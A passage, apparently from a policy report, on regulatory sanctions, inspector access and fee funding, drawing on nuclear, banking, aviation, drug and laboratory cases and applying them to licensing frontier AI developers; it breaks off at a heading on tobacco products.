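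The model leaves out the effect on other companies. Closing one firm may frighten the rest into cooperating, which would make revocation more worthwhile in an industry with many firms. The model also assumes that officials fairly weigh the harm of closing a firm against the harm of letting it operate. In practice, voters would blame officials for a blackout the same day, while the accident they were trying to prevent might never happen.

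### The ladder of sanctions

The best-known case for smaller penalties is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, then moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspension and finally revocation of the license. It moves up only while the company resists, and back down when the company cooperates.

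They argued that a regulator with only one drastic penalty has little power, because using it is politically impossible except in extraordinary cases. A regulator with a series of increasingly severe penalties can always make the threat of the next one believable. The heaviest penalty still matters, because a company that knows penalties can escalate that far is more likely to settle while they are still mild.

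Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating sanctions step by step can be wrong where the risk is catastrophic, because the disaster may happen before the regulator reaches the stronger sanctions. They also pointed out that competition or a company's internal culture may influence its behavior more than the regulator does. Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of Australian competition enforcement, argues that if a regulator imposes serious penalties for conduct that politicians and the public don't regard as seriously wrong, business may respond by lobbying to weaken the regulator.

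These are good reasons to let a regulator skip steps and to have the legislature approve the heavy penalties in advance, but they don't justify having no sanctions between a warning letter and closure.

### Reactors: many grounds for revocation, few closures

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, for failure to operate the plant according to its license, or for breaking any NRC regulation. Turning away an inspector breaks 10 CFR 50.70, so it would be grounds for revocation. The NRC must normally give the operator written notice and a chance to comply first. It can skip that step if the breach was willful, as turning away an inspector usually would be, or if public safety requires it.

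Congress also planned for cases where the public needs a plant to keep running. Under section 188, the NRC can revoke the license, take possession of the plant and have it operated for as long as necessary, while compensating the owner. In the model, this replaces the harm of closing the plant with the smaller cost and risk of changing operators. But the NRC is not a power company and would probably have to find another utility willing to run the plant.

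No US power reactor appears to have lost its operating license as a punishment. The NRC has instead ordered plants to shut down, though rarely. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) counted five operating plants that the agency had shut down in 25 years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*, the NRC ordered five reactors at four sites to shut down in March 1979 after errors turned up in calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

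GAO also examined five plants that the NRC had allowed to keep running despite long records of violations. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the NRC recommended an extra pump in 1979 to supply water to the steam generators in an emergency. The utility took five years to agree, and the existing pumps failed in June 1985, before it had installed the new one. The NRC admitted to Congress that it had waited too long. At a hearing in May 1986 its commissioners could not agree on how much risk would justify closing a plant.

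GAO recommended guidelines so that utilities would know what might lead to a shutdown. The NRC declined because, according to GAO, it believed it already had a sound process and did not want to set out criteria that utilities and the public could consult. An NRC research director argued that the decision had to depend on each plant's design, staff and license. That is a fair objection to a general formula for safety, but a much weaker one for access, because officials can establish whether an inspector was let in far more easily than whether a plant has become too dangerous to run.

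Fines are one penalty the NRC can use short of revoking a license. Congress first authorized them in 1969, for violations that, in the NRC's words, "otherwise could be enforced only by the extreme measure of license revocation". The maximum was then $5,000 per violation and $25,000 in any 30 days. It is now $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*.

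The NRC seldom comes near that limit. It proposed $203,400 in fines in all of 2025, less than the maximum for one violation on one day, and none of it was for a reactor licensee, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The agency regards the large share of violation notices without fines as a good sign that most license holders find and fix their own problems. That is plausible, but the absence of fines against reactor licensees also leaves little recent evidence of what the NRC would do to a reactor operator that refused to cooperate.

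### Peach Bottom, 1987–1989

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. One of the plant's two reactors was already down for refueling, and a week later the agency ordered the other to shut within 36 hours. The NRC (1987) reported that staff had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, especially on the night shift, and that managers knew or should have known. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

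Earlier penalties had little effect. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, paid $485,000 in fines between 1970 and 1987, according to GAO's 1989 review of the case, *Nuclear Regulation*. The shutdown cost it about $250 million, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power. The NRC also proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and, for the first time, fines for individual operators. The operators' fines were only $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

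The company had to submit a detailed plan before it could ask to restart. It replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, and about half of the new ones came from outside, according to a March 1989 memo filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988). It also began promoting people for performance instead of seniority. Of the 39 control room operators at the plant when the NRC voted to allow a restart in 1989, 24 had worked there before the shutdown. They had less comfortable chairs and had been retrained.

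The NRC could justify this order because it could reverse it. The utility could buy power elsewhere, and the plant would reopen once the company had changed. Revoking the license would have caused a much larger loss while adding little safety. The order also made delay expensive for the company, as the production cap later did for Boeing.

But the agency had no written standard for ending the shutdown. GAO recommended one that included an approved plan, inspections to check it, independent review and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines covering all four in March 1990. A company that knows what will end a suspension has more reason to comply with it.

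### Ending a bank's insurance or charter

A bank can lose its deposit insurance or its charter, and either loss would usually put it out of business. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(a), the FDIC may end the insurance of a bank that is in an unsafe condition, follows unsafe practices, or violates a law, an order or a written condition. The FDIC must first notify the bank's main supervisor, so the supervisor can try to get the problem corrected, and then offer the bank a hearing. After termination, existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years.

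Customers of a small bank could use that time to move their money, but many customers of a large bank would leave as soon as they heard the news, starting with businesses whose balances exceed the insurance limit. The large bank would probably fail, and the FDIC would have to cover the insured deposits as a result of carrying out its own threat.

After the BCCI scandal, Congress tried to make the loss of a charter more certain. Under 12 U.S.C. 93(d), enacted in 1992, the Comptroller must announce an intention to terminate the charter of any national bank convicted of money laundering, and must schedule a hearing. The Comptroller then considers, among other things, whether senior managers were involved, whether the bank cooperated, and whether the local community would lose adequate banking services. No major bank appears to have lost its charter this way.

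The hearing is mandatory only after a conviction, so prosecutors, who choose the charges, now in effect decide whether to risk a bank's charter. By the time of the largest cases, they had become wary of destroying companies.

### Arthur Andersen and the fear of closing a firm

Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms, audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Clients began leaving before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June. Federal securities rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

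The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then there was no business left to restore.

The collapse also left only four firms able to audit most of the largest companies. When prosecutors found that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, they agreed in 2005 to defer the charges. KPMG paid $456 million, admitted wrongdoing and accepted an outside monitor. A conviction might have left only three firms. In the model's terms, closing one firm makes closing the next more harmful, so each use of the penalty makes the threat of using it again less believable.

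HSBC received similar treatment in 2012 after Mexican drug traffickers laundered money through its US bank. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor for five years, but avoided a conviction. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported in 2016 that senior Justice Department officials, concerned about the financial system, had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute. Still, the threat of conviction led HSBC to give the monitor continuing access to the bank.

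Officials may have drawn too broad a lesson from Arthur Andersen's collapse. Gabriel Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. But prosecutors may have avoided charging the companies most likely to collapse. His finding is also less reassuring about companies that cannot operate without a license.

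TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 came closest to testing the 1992 law. Criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank admitted to a conspiracy that included money laundering, but prosecutors charged it under the general federal conspiracy statute instead of the laundering statute, under which a conviction makes a charter hearing mandatory. Senator Warren accused the Justice Department of letting the bank escape the full legal consequences. Drafters who make revocation automatic should expect officials to avoid triggering it.

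### Asset caps on Wells Fargo and TD Bank

Regulators have had more success with limits on growth. Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in fines, a small sum for a company that earned more than $20 billion a year. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. According to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), the Fed also said the bank would replace three board members.

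The bank's managers at first expected the cap to last about a year, but it lasted more than seven. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% while Wells Fargo's barely changed, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. The cap did much less harm to the public. Existing customers kept their accounts, and companies whose deposits Wells Fargo turned away could take them to other banks. When the pandemic made lending to small businesses urgent in April 2020, the Fed excluded certain emergency loans from the cap.

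To end the cap, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the changes. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced in June 2025 that the bank had met these conditions. The rest of the order stayed in force until March 2026, when the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that the improvements worked, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that this left Wells Fargo with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years.

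The cap was not the only cause, since Wells Fargo also replaced its chief executive twice and worked under orders from other regulators. The bank took seven years to fix its controls, which suggests that even an expensive cap does not guarantee a quick repair. But the Fed kept the cap in place throughout, which it could hardly have done with an order to close the bank.

In October 2024, the OCC capped the assets of TD's two US banks at about $434 billion. It could increase the pressure by making them shrink by up to 7% if they missed deadlines for fixing their controls. The cap came with about $3 billion in penalties from several agencies. TD sold loans and securities to make room for new business, suspended its medium-term financial targets, and planned to spend about $500 million on controls in the following year. It also brought forward a change of chief executive. The penalties and the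 guilty plea contributed to these changes too, but the cap kept costing TD money after it had paid the fines.

### Sanctions between a warning and revocation

A drafter should give the regulator several sanctions it could use against the largest license holder without hurting the public much. These sanctions should apply to refusing or misleading inspectors as well as to operating unsafely.

**Daily fines** can start soonest. They should grow with the company, because a fixed fine deters a larger company less. At the NRC's current maximum, one violation lasting a year would cost about $136 million, which a company with $50 billion in revenue could treat as an expense. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a better model for large firms. It allows fines of up to 5% of average daily worldwide revenue for each day that a very large online platform refuses an inspection, or up to nearly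 $7 million a day for the same company.

**Suspending one activity** suits a dispute about one part of the business. If a company keeps inspectors out of a laboratory, the regulator could stop work in that laboratory and let the rest of the company keep operating. The FAA did something similar when it stopped letting Boeing certify its own airplanes. The drafter should define activities narrowly, so that suspending one does not close the whole company.

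**Caps on growth** should last until an outside review confirms that the company has fixed its problems. The regulator should be able to tighten a cap if the company misses deadlines, as the OCC can with TD, and to allow narrow exceptions for emergencies.

**Removing managers** leaves the service running under other people. Federal bank regulators can already remove officers, and the NRC can bar individuals from the nuclear industry. A manager deserves a hearing, but until it takes place, a regulator could suspend one who had ordered staff to obstruct inspectors. Small fines on junior employees, like those at Peach Bottom, are a poor substitute for removing managers.

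The regulator should be free to start with any of these sanctions when waiting would be dangerous, and it still needs the power to revoke. To make that power more believable, the statute can require large license holders to keep a plan for handing essential services to another operator. It can also let the regulator appoint an operator, as section 188 does for reactors.

### A few AI developers that government relies on

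Suppose that only a few companies can build the most capable AI models, and that government agencies use those models every day. Closing one company would disrupt those agencies and its other customers, and leave the country more dependent on the remaining companies. If closure would cost $100 billion and a serious accident $500 billion, revocation would make sense only if the chance of an accident exceeded 20%. Few officials would be confident that the risk was that high, especially if inspectors had been shut out.

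A freeze on training larger models would be much easier to use, because customers could keep using the existing ones. If the freeze cost the public $2 billion, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that accident by more than 0.4 percentage points. It would still hurt a developer whose investors expect rapid growth, especially while its rivals kept training. Those figures are invented, but the difference between them would remain even if the assumptions changed a lot.

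The freeze would not help if the danger came from a model already in use. In that case, a regulator would need to suspend the model, or a particular use of it, within hours, through something like the emergency orders in some AI bills. Such an order would be easier to give if government agencies could switch suppliers quickly. Otherwise the defense department might ask the regulator not to act against its supplier, and the supplier would know that.

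## Paying for inspectors through fees on license holders

An agency with a right of entry still needs money to send inspectors. Nuclear plants and national banks pay for their own inspectors through supervisory assessments, which are charges that cover the cost of supervising them. Boeing pays no such charge, because Congress funds the FAA. Assessments spare taxpayers most of the cost, but they make the agency rely on money from the companies it inspects. How much that matters depends largely on whether a company can choose its regulator.

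### Hourly bills and annual fees for reactors

42 U.S.C. 2215 requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget through fees, except for the cost of work that Congress has excluded. Under 10 CFR Part 170, the NRC bills a company, mostly by the hour, for work on that company's own plant, such as an inspection. Under Part 171, it spreads the remaining cost across license holders as an annual fee.

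The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million, of which the agency had to recover $818.8 million. It expected to collect $188.2 million of that from service fees and $630.6 million from annual fees. The hourly rate is $337. The annual fee for each of the 95 operating reactors is $5.55 million, plus $325,000 toward the NRC's work on spent fuel and closed reactors.

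More than half of the NRC's hourly rate pays for support and overhead rather than the inspector. The NRC assumes that each employee spends 1,481 hours a year on direct work, so the full cost per employee is about $499,000 a year.

The NRC gains nothing by billing extra hours, since the annual fee covers whatever the service fees do not. For the same reason, when inspectors work fewer hours, the industry saves less than the drop in service fees. The 2026 inspection cuts remove 773 hours a year at a typical site, worth about $260,000 at the current rate, but some of that cost could return through the annual fee. Between 2025 and 2026, the annual fee per reactor rose by $235,000, partly because expected service fees from reactors fell by $15.5 million.

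Companies can also pay, through the annual fee, for work that has little to do with them. In the September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Kaptur and Murray asked how the cost of rewriting the NRC's rules would affect the fees that medical and other users of radioactive material pay.

Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend, and the NRC then sets its fees to match. Section 2215 also limits a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation.

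Charging the industry also does not ensure that an agency has enough staff. The NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, giving 18 people a total of $335,000.

### Bank assessments and insurance premiums

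The OCC has more freedom. It receives no money from Congress, and the Comptroller alone decides what to charge banks and how to spend the proceeds, according to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. Assessments raised $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 94% of the agency's funding.

A bank's assessment depends mainly on its assets, and the rate declines as the bank gets bigger. Under the 2026 schedule in *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), a bank with $1 billion in assets pays about $92,000 a year. A bank with $1 trillion pays about $55 million, about 600 times as much for 1,000 times the assets. A CAMELS rating of 3 adds 50% to the charge on a bank's first $250 billion in assets, and a 4 or 5 doubles it. The surcharge makes troubled banks pay for the extra supervision they need, but it also gives them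 another reason to dispute a bad rating.

The FDIC pays its examiners from the same fund that protects depositors. Banks pay premiums into the fund, which Congress requires to hold at least 1.35% of insured deposits (regreport.info, *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund*, 2025). The fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the FDIC collected $3 billion in premiums and spent $0.6 billion on operations.

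The FDIC's board approves the agency's budget, and Congress sets only the inspector general's part of it. *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget* (Gentry, 2025) sets out a budget of $2.49 billion that includes 1,506 examiners who check banks for risk.

### What Congress can cut, and what a shutdown stops

Congress decides the FAA's budget each year and draws much of it from a trust fund supported by taxes on airline tickets and fuel. The four arrangements differ most in who controls the money:

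| Agency | Who sets the amount | Can Congress cut it? | What happens in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Congress sets the budget, and the NRC calculates fees to recover it | Yes, every year | The NRC uses leftover funds first; resident inspectors stay on after those run out |
| OCC | The Comptroller | Only by changing the law | Work continues |
| FDIC | The FDIC's board, within limits set by Congress | Only by changing the law, except for the inspector general's budget | Work continues |
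| FAA | Congress | Yes, every year | Staff whose work protects safety may have to work unpaid |

In October 2013 the NRC ran out of leftover money after ten days and stopped most of its work, though plant inspections continued, according to OHS Online's *U.S. Nuclear Inspectors Still Working, NRC Shut Down* (2013). For the October 2025 shutdown, the NRC planned to send 1,837 employees home and keep about 571, according to ANS's *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025). If the money ran out, resident inspectors would stay on but other inspections would stop. The NRC got through October 2025 on leftover funds.

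The FAA is less protected from shutdowns. In the shutdown that began in December 2018, it sent many safety inspectors home and recalled some of them weeks later. During the 43-day shutdown in 2025, its inspectors at Boeing kept working but air traffic controllers went unpaid, according to *New government shutdown deadline looms over holiday travel* (Tronco, 2026). The temporary funding described in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) lasts only through December 11, 2026.

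A drafter can avoid this problem by letting the agency spend its fees without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). The Bureau, which enforces consumer finance laws, draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a limit set by Congress. A lenders' group argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that the government may spend only money Congress has appropriated. The Court held, seven to two, that a law satisfies the rule if it identifies where the money comes from and what the agency may spend it on.

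The Bureau's money does not come from fees, but a statute that names a fee and its purpose should meet the same test. The drafter should also limit the amount. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld charges with no fixed maximum on telephone companies, partly because the statute let the agency raise only what was sufficient for the program.

Permanent funding protects an agency from missed budget deadlines, but not from its own leaders or a determined Congress. In February 2025 the Bureau's acting director declined to draw its next quarterly funding, and that July Congress cut the Bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The OCC expected its staff to fall from 3,482 in fiscal year 2025 to 2,767 in 2026, even though it had about $1.8 billion in reserve. The FDIC, which was not short of money either, proposed a budget with about 20% fewer positions than its original 2025 budget.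 The statutory minimum suggested for reactor inspectors would therefore protect access better than a generous fee.

### Banks that chose their supervisor

The main objection to assessments is that an agency funded by fees may try to please the companies that pay them. The risk is greatest where a company can take its fees to another regulator, as a bank can by changing its charter.

Countrywide Financial, then the largest US mortgage lender, owned a national bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised the bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised Countrywide as its parent company. In March 2007 the bank became a federal savings bank, which put both companies under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that an internal Countrywide paper from July 2006 had described OTS oversight of parent companies as less intrusive than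 the Federal Reserve's.

The OTS had good reason to want a large new member, as it already relied on Washington Mutual for roughly 12% to 15% of its revenue. But Countrywide had already made many of its bad loans under its previous supervisors by March 2007, so the switch to the OTS cannot explain most of its losses. Countrywide nearly ran out of funding that August, and Bank of America agreed to buy it in January 2008.

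Binyamin Appelbaum (2009) reported in The Washington Post that at least 30 banks had escaped federal regulatory action since 2000 by moving to state supervision. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), Marcelo Rezende found that agencies gave incoming banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised. The incoming banks then failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that the agencies had rated them too generously.

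Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which provides the best comparison of supervisors. Because a bank does not choose which examiner comes next, differences in ratings mostly reflect the examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures.

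This shows that a bank can gain by choosing its supervisor, but not that fees make supervisors lenient. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no evidence that examiners acted out of self-interest. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, by Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela (2018), provides more direct evidence about fees. It found that banks paying higher fees faced more lenient regulation.

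After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress generally barred banks from changing charters to escape serious enforcement orders, but it still let them choose between state and national charters. State-chartered banks pay their state for examinations, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve generally do not charge them for routine ones, so the OCC also has to compete on price when it sets fees for national banks.

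The August 2025 fee reduction announced by the OCC (2025) was the agency's fifth since 2017. The OCC will cut its main rates by another 25% in 2027, and its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* states that this supports its efforts to "encourage new entrants to the federal banking system". The OCC's large surplus is a legitimate reason to lower fees, but an agency that openly tries to attract banks also has a reason to avoid a reputation for strict examinations.

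### Fees that a company cannot take elsewhere

A reactor operator has no alternative to the NRC, so the NRC cannot attract operators from another agency by being lenient. If one reactor closes, the others cover its share of the annual fees, and the NRC collects the same total. Palisades, a Michigan plant that returned to operating status in 2025, now pays the same annual fee as the other 94 reactors. Without it, each of them would owe about $59,000 more.

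Inspectors paid from taxes can also grow too close to a company. In 2008 a House committee investigated why an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 airplanes that had missed required inspections for cracks. The FAA did not depend on Southwest's fees, yet it had a program that treated airlines as its customers. Its later reliance on Boeing's paperwork raises a similar concern. Officials can become lenient because they want a job in the industry, trust people they work with every day, or fear complaints to Congress.

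Compulsory fees therefore remove only one source of leniency. They also work less well in a very small industry, where the agency might hesitate to revoke a license because losing one company would sharply raise the others' fees.

### Dividing the cost of ten inspectors

If an agency placed two resident inspectors at each of five AI developers, and each inspector cost $1 million a year including support staff, equipment and overhead, the total would be $10 million a year. The assumed cost per inspector is about twice the NRC's full cost per direct employee, to allow for higher pay and technical support. The inspector numbers and costs are invented for illustration, as are the figures for the developers' spending on computing power.

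| Developer | Annual computing spend | Equal shares | Shares by computing spend | Half of the total by each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $2 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| B | $30 billion | $2 million | $3 million | $2.5 million |
| C | $20 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| D | $8 billion | $2 million | $0.8 million | $1.4 million |
| E | $2 billion | $2 million | $0.2 million | $1.1 million |
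| **Total** | **$100 billion** | **$10 million** | **$10 million** | **$10 million** |

If developers split the fees equally, each pays what it costs the agency, since each has two inspectors. Equal shares are also easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. But developer E pays 0.1% of its computing spend, 20 times the rate that developer A pays.

Dividing the cost in proportion to computing spend charges every license holder 0.01% of that spend, but A then provides 40% of the agency's income, a far larger share than the OTS received from Washington Mutual. The combined method reduces A's share to 30% and still gives E some relief. If E needed more help, Congress could pay part of its bill, as it does for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors. Those companies pay the NRC $154 an hour for certain work instead of $337.

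If a developer leaves, the agency should be able to bill the remaining developers for the shortfall, and it should keep a reserve so that it does not have to do so immediately. If A left and the agency still needed $10 million, B's bill under the computing method would rise from $3 million to $5 million. A reserve would give the agency time to reassign A's two inspectors and reduce the total it needs to collect.

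The definition of computing spend should also include rented computers and purchases by affiliates, or A could lower its bill by having a sister company buy the chips. An auditor should confirm the previous year's figure, and the agency should keep both the figure and the bill confidential, because competitors could use the bill to calculate what a developer had spent.

Even if the inspectors cost five times as much, the total would be only 0.05% of these developers' computing spend. The industry could easily afford them, so the agency would probably have more trouble recruiting qualified people than paying for them.

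## Licensing an industry that is already operating

Before 1954, no private American company could own a nuclear reactor. When Congress allowed private ownership, it required a license from the start, so no company was already running an unlicensed reactor. Frontier AI developers already have products and customers, and the 2026 executive order on AI disclaimed mandatory licensing. A legislature that wanted to license these developers would have to decide what they may do from the day the law passes until an agency rules on their applications.

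Legislatures have offered existing firms a benefit for joining the licensing system, exempted them, set them a deadline, or let them keep operating provisionally. An agency can take decades to decide whether to license an existing firm, so drafters should give inspectors access before that decision.

### A tax that made bankers want a charter

In February 1863 Congress created the national bank charter, which came with federal examiners. Existing state banks could apply but did not have to, and most did not. According to the OCC's history of the period, bankers disliked the capital requirements, the limits on real estate lending and the prospect of tougher oversight. By the end of 1864, 683 banks had national charters (Federal Reserve History, *National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864*). More than 1,100 state banks still refused to convert (*Financial History*, 2011).

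In March 1865 Congress raised the tax on state bank notes to 10%. At the time, banks made many of their loans in their own paper notes, so a bank that earned 7% on such a loan would lose money after paying the tax. The value of state bank notes in circulation fell from $143 million in 1865 to $4 million by 1867. The OCC reports that only 300 of the 1,600 state banks that existed in 1860 remained by 1866. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869).

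Congress had not ordered any bank to accept federal examination, but a bank had to accept it to run a profitable business. The tax applied only to notes, though, so state banks recovered as customers came to prefer checking accounts and banks could do without notes. The country ended up with both state and national banks, as the Museum of American Finance's *National Bank Note* explains. This kind of pressure works only while firms need what the government taxes or withholds.

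### Examining 7,785 banks in three months

In 1933 thousands of state banks let federal examiners in because they wanted deposit insurance. Congress created the FDIC that June, and insurance was to begin on January 1, 1934. Banks in the Federal Reserve System joined automatically if the Treasury had licensed them to reopen after that year's banking crisis. Banks outside the System needed a certificate of solvency from their state and an FDIC examination. More than 7,800 banks outside the System, or 85% of all such banks in the country, applied before the end of 1933.

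The FDIC set up its examination division on October 1, leaving three months until the end of the year. It borrowed examiners from the OCC and the states, hired experienced bankers, and had 1,676 examiners in the field by December 8. They completed 7,785 examinations by the end of the month, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1935).

The FDIC met its deadline by setting a low standard. A bank qualified if its assets covered what it owed depositors and other creditors, even if nothing was left for its shareholders. About 1,000 banks failed even this test at first. Most then qualified by raising money locally, getting guarantees from their directors, selling bad assets to local backers or accepting government investment. About 140 still did not qualify.

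By the end of 1934, examiners had re-examined the banks they had admitted, starting with the weakest, and the number with no sound capital had fallen from 744 to 45. Government investment in the banks accounted for part of that drop. The FDIC also acknowledged that its hastily assembled examiners varied widely in experience. Still, a quick check of every firm against a minimum standard, followed by a more careful one within a year, is a good model for an agency that has to start fast.

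A firm that joins a regulatory scheme for a benefit can also leave it. When 192 banks withdrew from the insurance fund on July 1, 1934, the FDIC refunded 97% of what they had paid. State regulators could still examine those banks, but in an industry with no other regulator, none could examine the firms that left.

### Grandfather certificates for airlines

In the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), the U.S. Congress gave existing airlines a much easier path to a certificate. An airline that was already flying had 120 days to apply and could keep flying its routes until a new agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, ruled on the application. If the airline had operated continuously since May 14, 1938, the agency had to grant the certificate "upon proof of such fact only", unless the airline's service had been inadequate and inefficient. Favorable treatment for businesses that existed before a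 rule is called grandfathering. The qualifying date fell about six weeks before the law passed, so nobody could qualify by starting an airline that summer.

The Act gave the agency access "at all times" to the land, buildings, equipment and records of any carrier, and let it decide what records carriers had to keep. Because these powers applied to carriers and not just to certificate holders, they covered an airline whose application was still pending.

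The agency and its successor, the Civil Aeronautics Board, ruled on 23 applications from domestic airlines by 1941 and rejected three. This caused little disruption, but the favored airlines kept their advantage for four decades. After 1950, 79 airlines applied for the certificate required to fly major routes, and the Board had approved none of them when the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* argued against the system in the 1970s. Grandfathering contributed to this by creating a group of established companies that the Board came to protect, but it was not the only cause, since the Board could have admitted newcomers.

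Exemptions for minor operators can also grow. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Bd. v. Am. Air Transp., Inc* (1952), in December 1938 the agency excused airlines without regular schedules from most of the Act's economic rules, but not its safety rules. More than 150 airlines eventually used this exemption to start flying without a certificate. The Act's access clause was among the economic rules, so a broadly worded exemption could have removed it by accident. A drafter should therefore keep the access clause separate from any rules the agency may waive.

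### Old drugs and a review that never quite ended

From 1938 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress required companies to show that their drugs also worked, including drugs the FDA had already approved. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate more than 3,400 of them.

*A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) gives the FDA's estimate that each approved drug had about five similar products on the market that also depended on the outcome of its review. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the reviewed drugs effective for at least one use. It issued another final decision on May 27, 2026, almost 64 years after the law passed, and five proceedings remain open, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

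The FDA lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open, and a manufacturer facing withdrawal can ask for a hearing. A company with a weak product therefore has an incentive to prolong the case. In February 2016, just under 250 listed products contained ingredients covered by open proceedings, and only about 50 of them were associated with approved products.

The 1962 law also required drug plants to register and the FDA to inspect them at least every two years, and it widened the range of records inspectors could see at plants making prescription drugs. Inspectors could check how a plant made a drug long before the FDA decided whether the drug worked.

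### Provisional registration for laboratories

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress required laboratories to register if they held certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) set out duties on security, records and inspections. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in its first year.

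Existing laboratories had until November 12, 2003, to comply fully. The FBI was supposed to have vetted everyone who needed access to the pathogens by then, and it asked for all applications by April 11. Of the 9,720 applications it received by November, only 11% arrived on time and 41% were missing information or had unusable fingerprints, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). Less than two weeks before the November deadline, the FBI replaced 18 experienced temporary staff with nine permanent employees who needed training, which cut the number of people it could vet each month from about 1,200 to 500.

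In October the American Society for Microbiology asked for a later deadline, according to The Scientist's *'Select agent' clearances delayed*. The government kept the deadline but created a provisional registration nine days before it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2003) allowed a laboratory to keep working if the FBI had the laboratory's complete information by the deadline and the laboratory met every other requirement. On November 12 the FBI had 3,855 applications pending, and the 908 people whose files were still incomplete could not work with the pathogens. By June 2004 only 401 applications were pending.

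The Agriculture Department, which ran a parallel program for animal and plant diseases, used provisional registration less carefully. It checked that a laboratory had submitted a security plan but not whether the plan was adequate, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2005). Officials said that avoiding disruption to research took priority. Inspections did not make up for this, because inspectors had no common procedure and did not always determine whether security was adequate. The department also had not compared the laboratories that reported having pathogens in 2002 with those that registered in 2003. When auditors prompted it to, it found three laboratories that held pathogens illegally, one of which had the virus that causes Eastern equine encephalitis, which kills about a third of the people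 it infects.

The provisional registrations also had no expiration date. Each lasted until the government granted or refused full registration, so the agency had no deadline for deciding.

### Tobacco products sold before 2007

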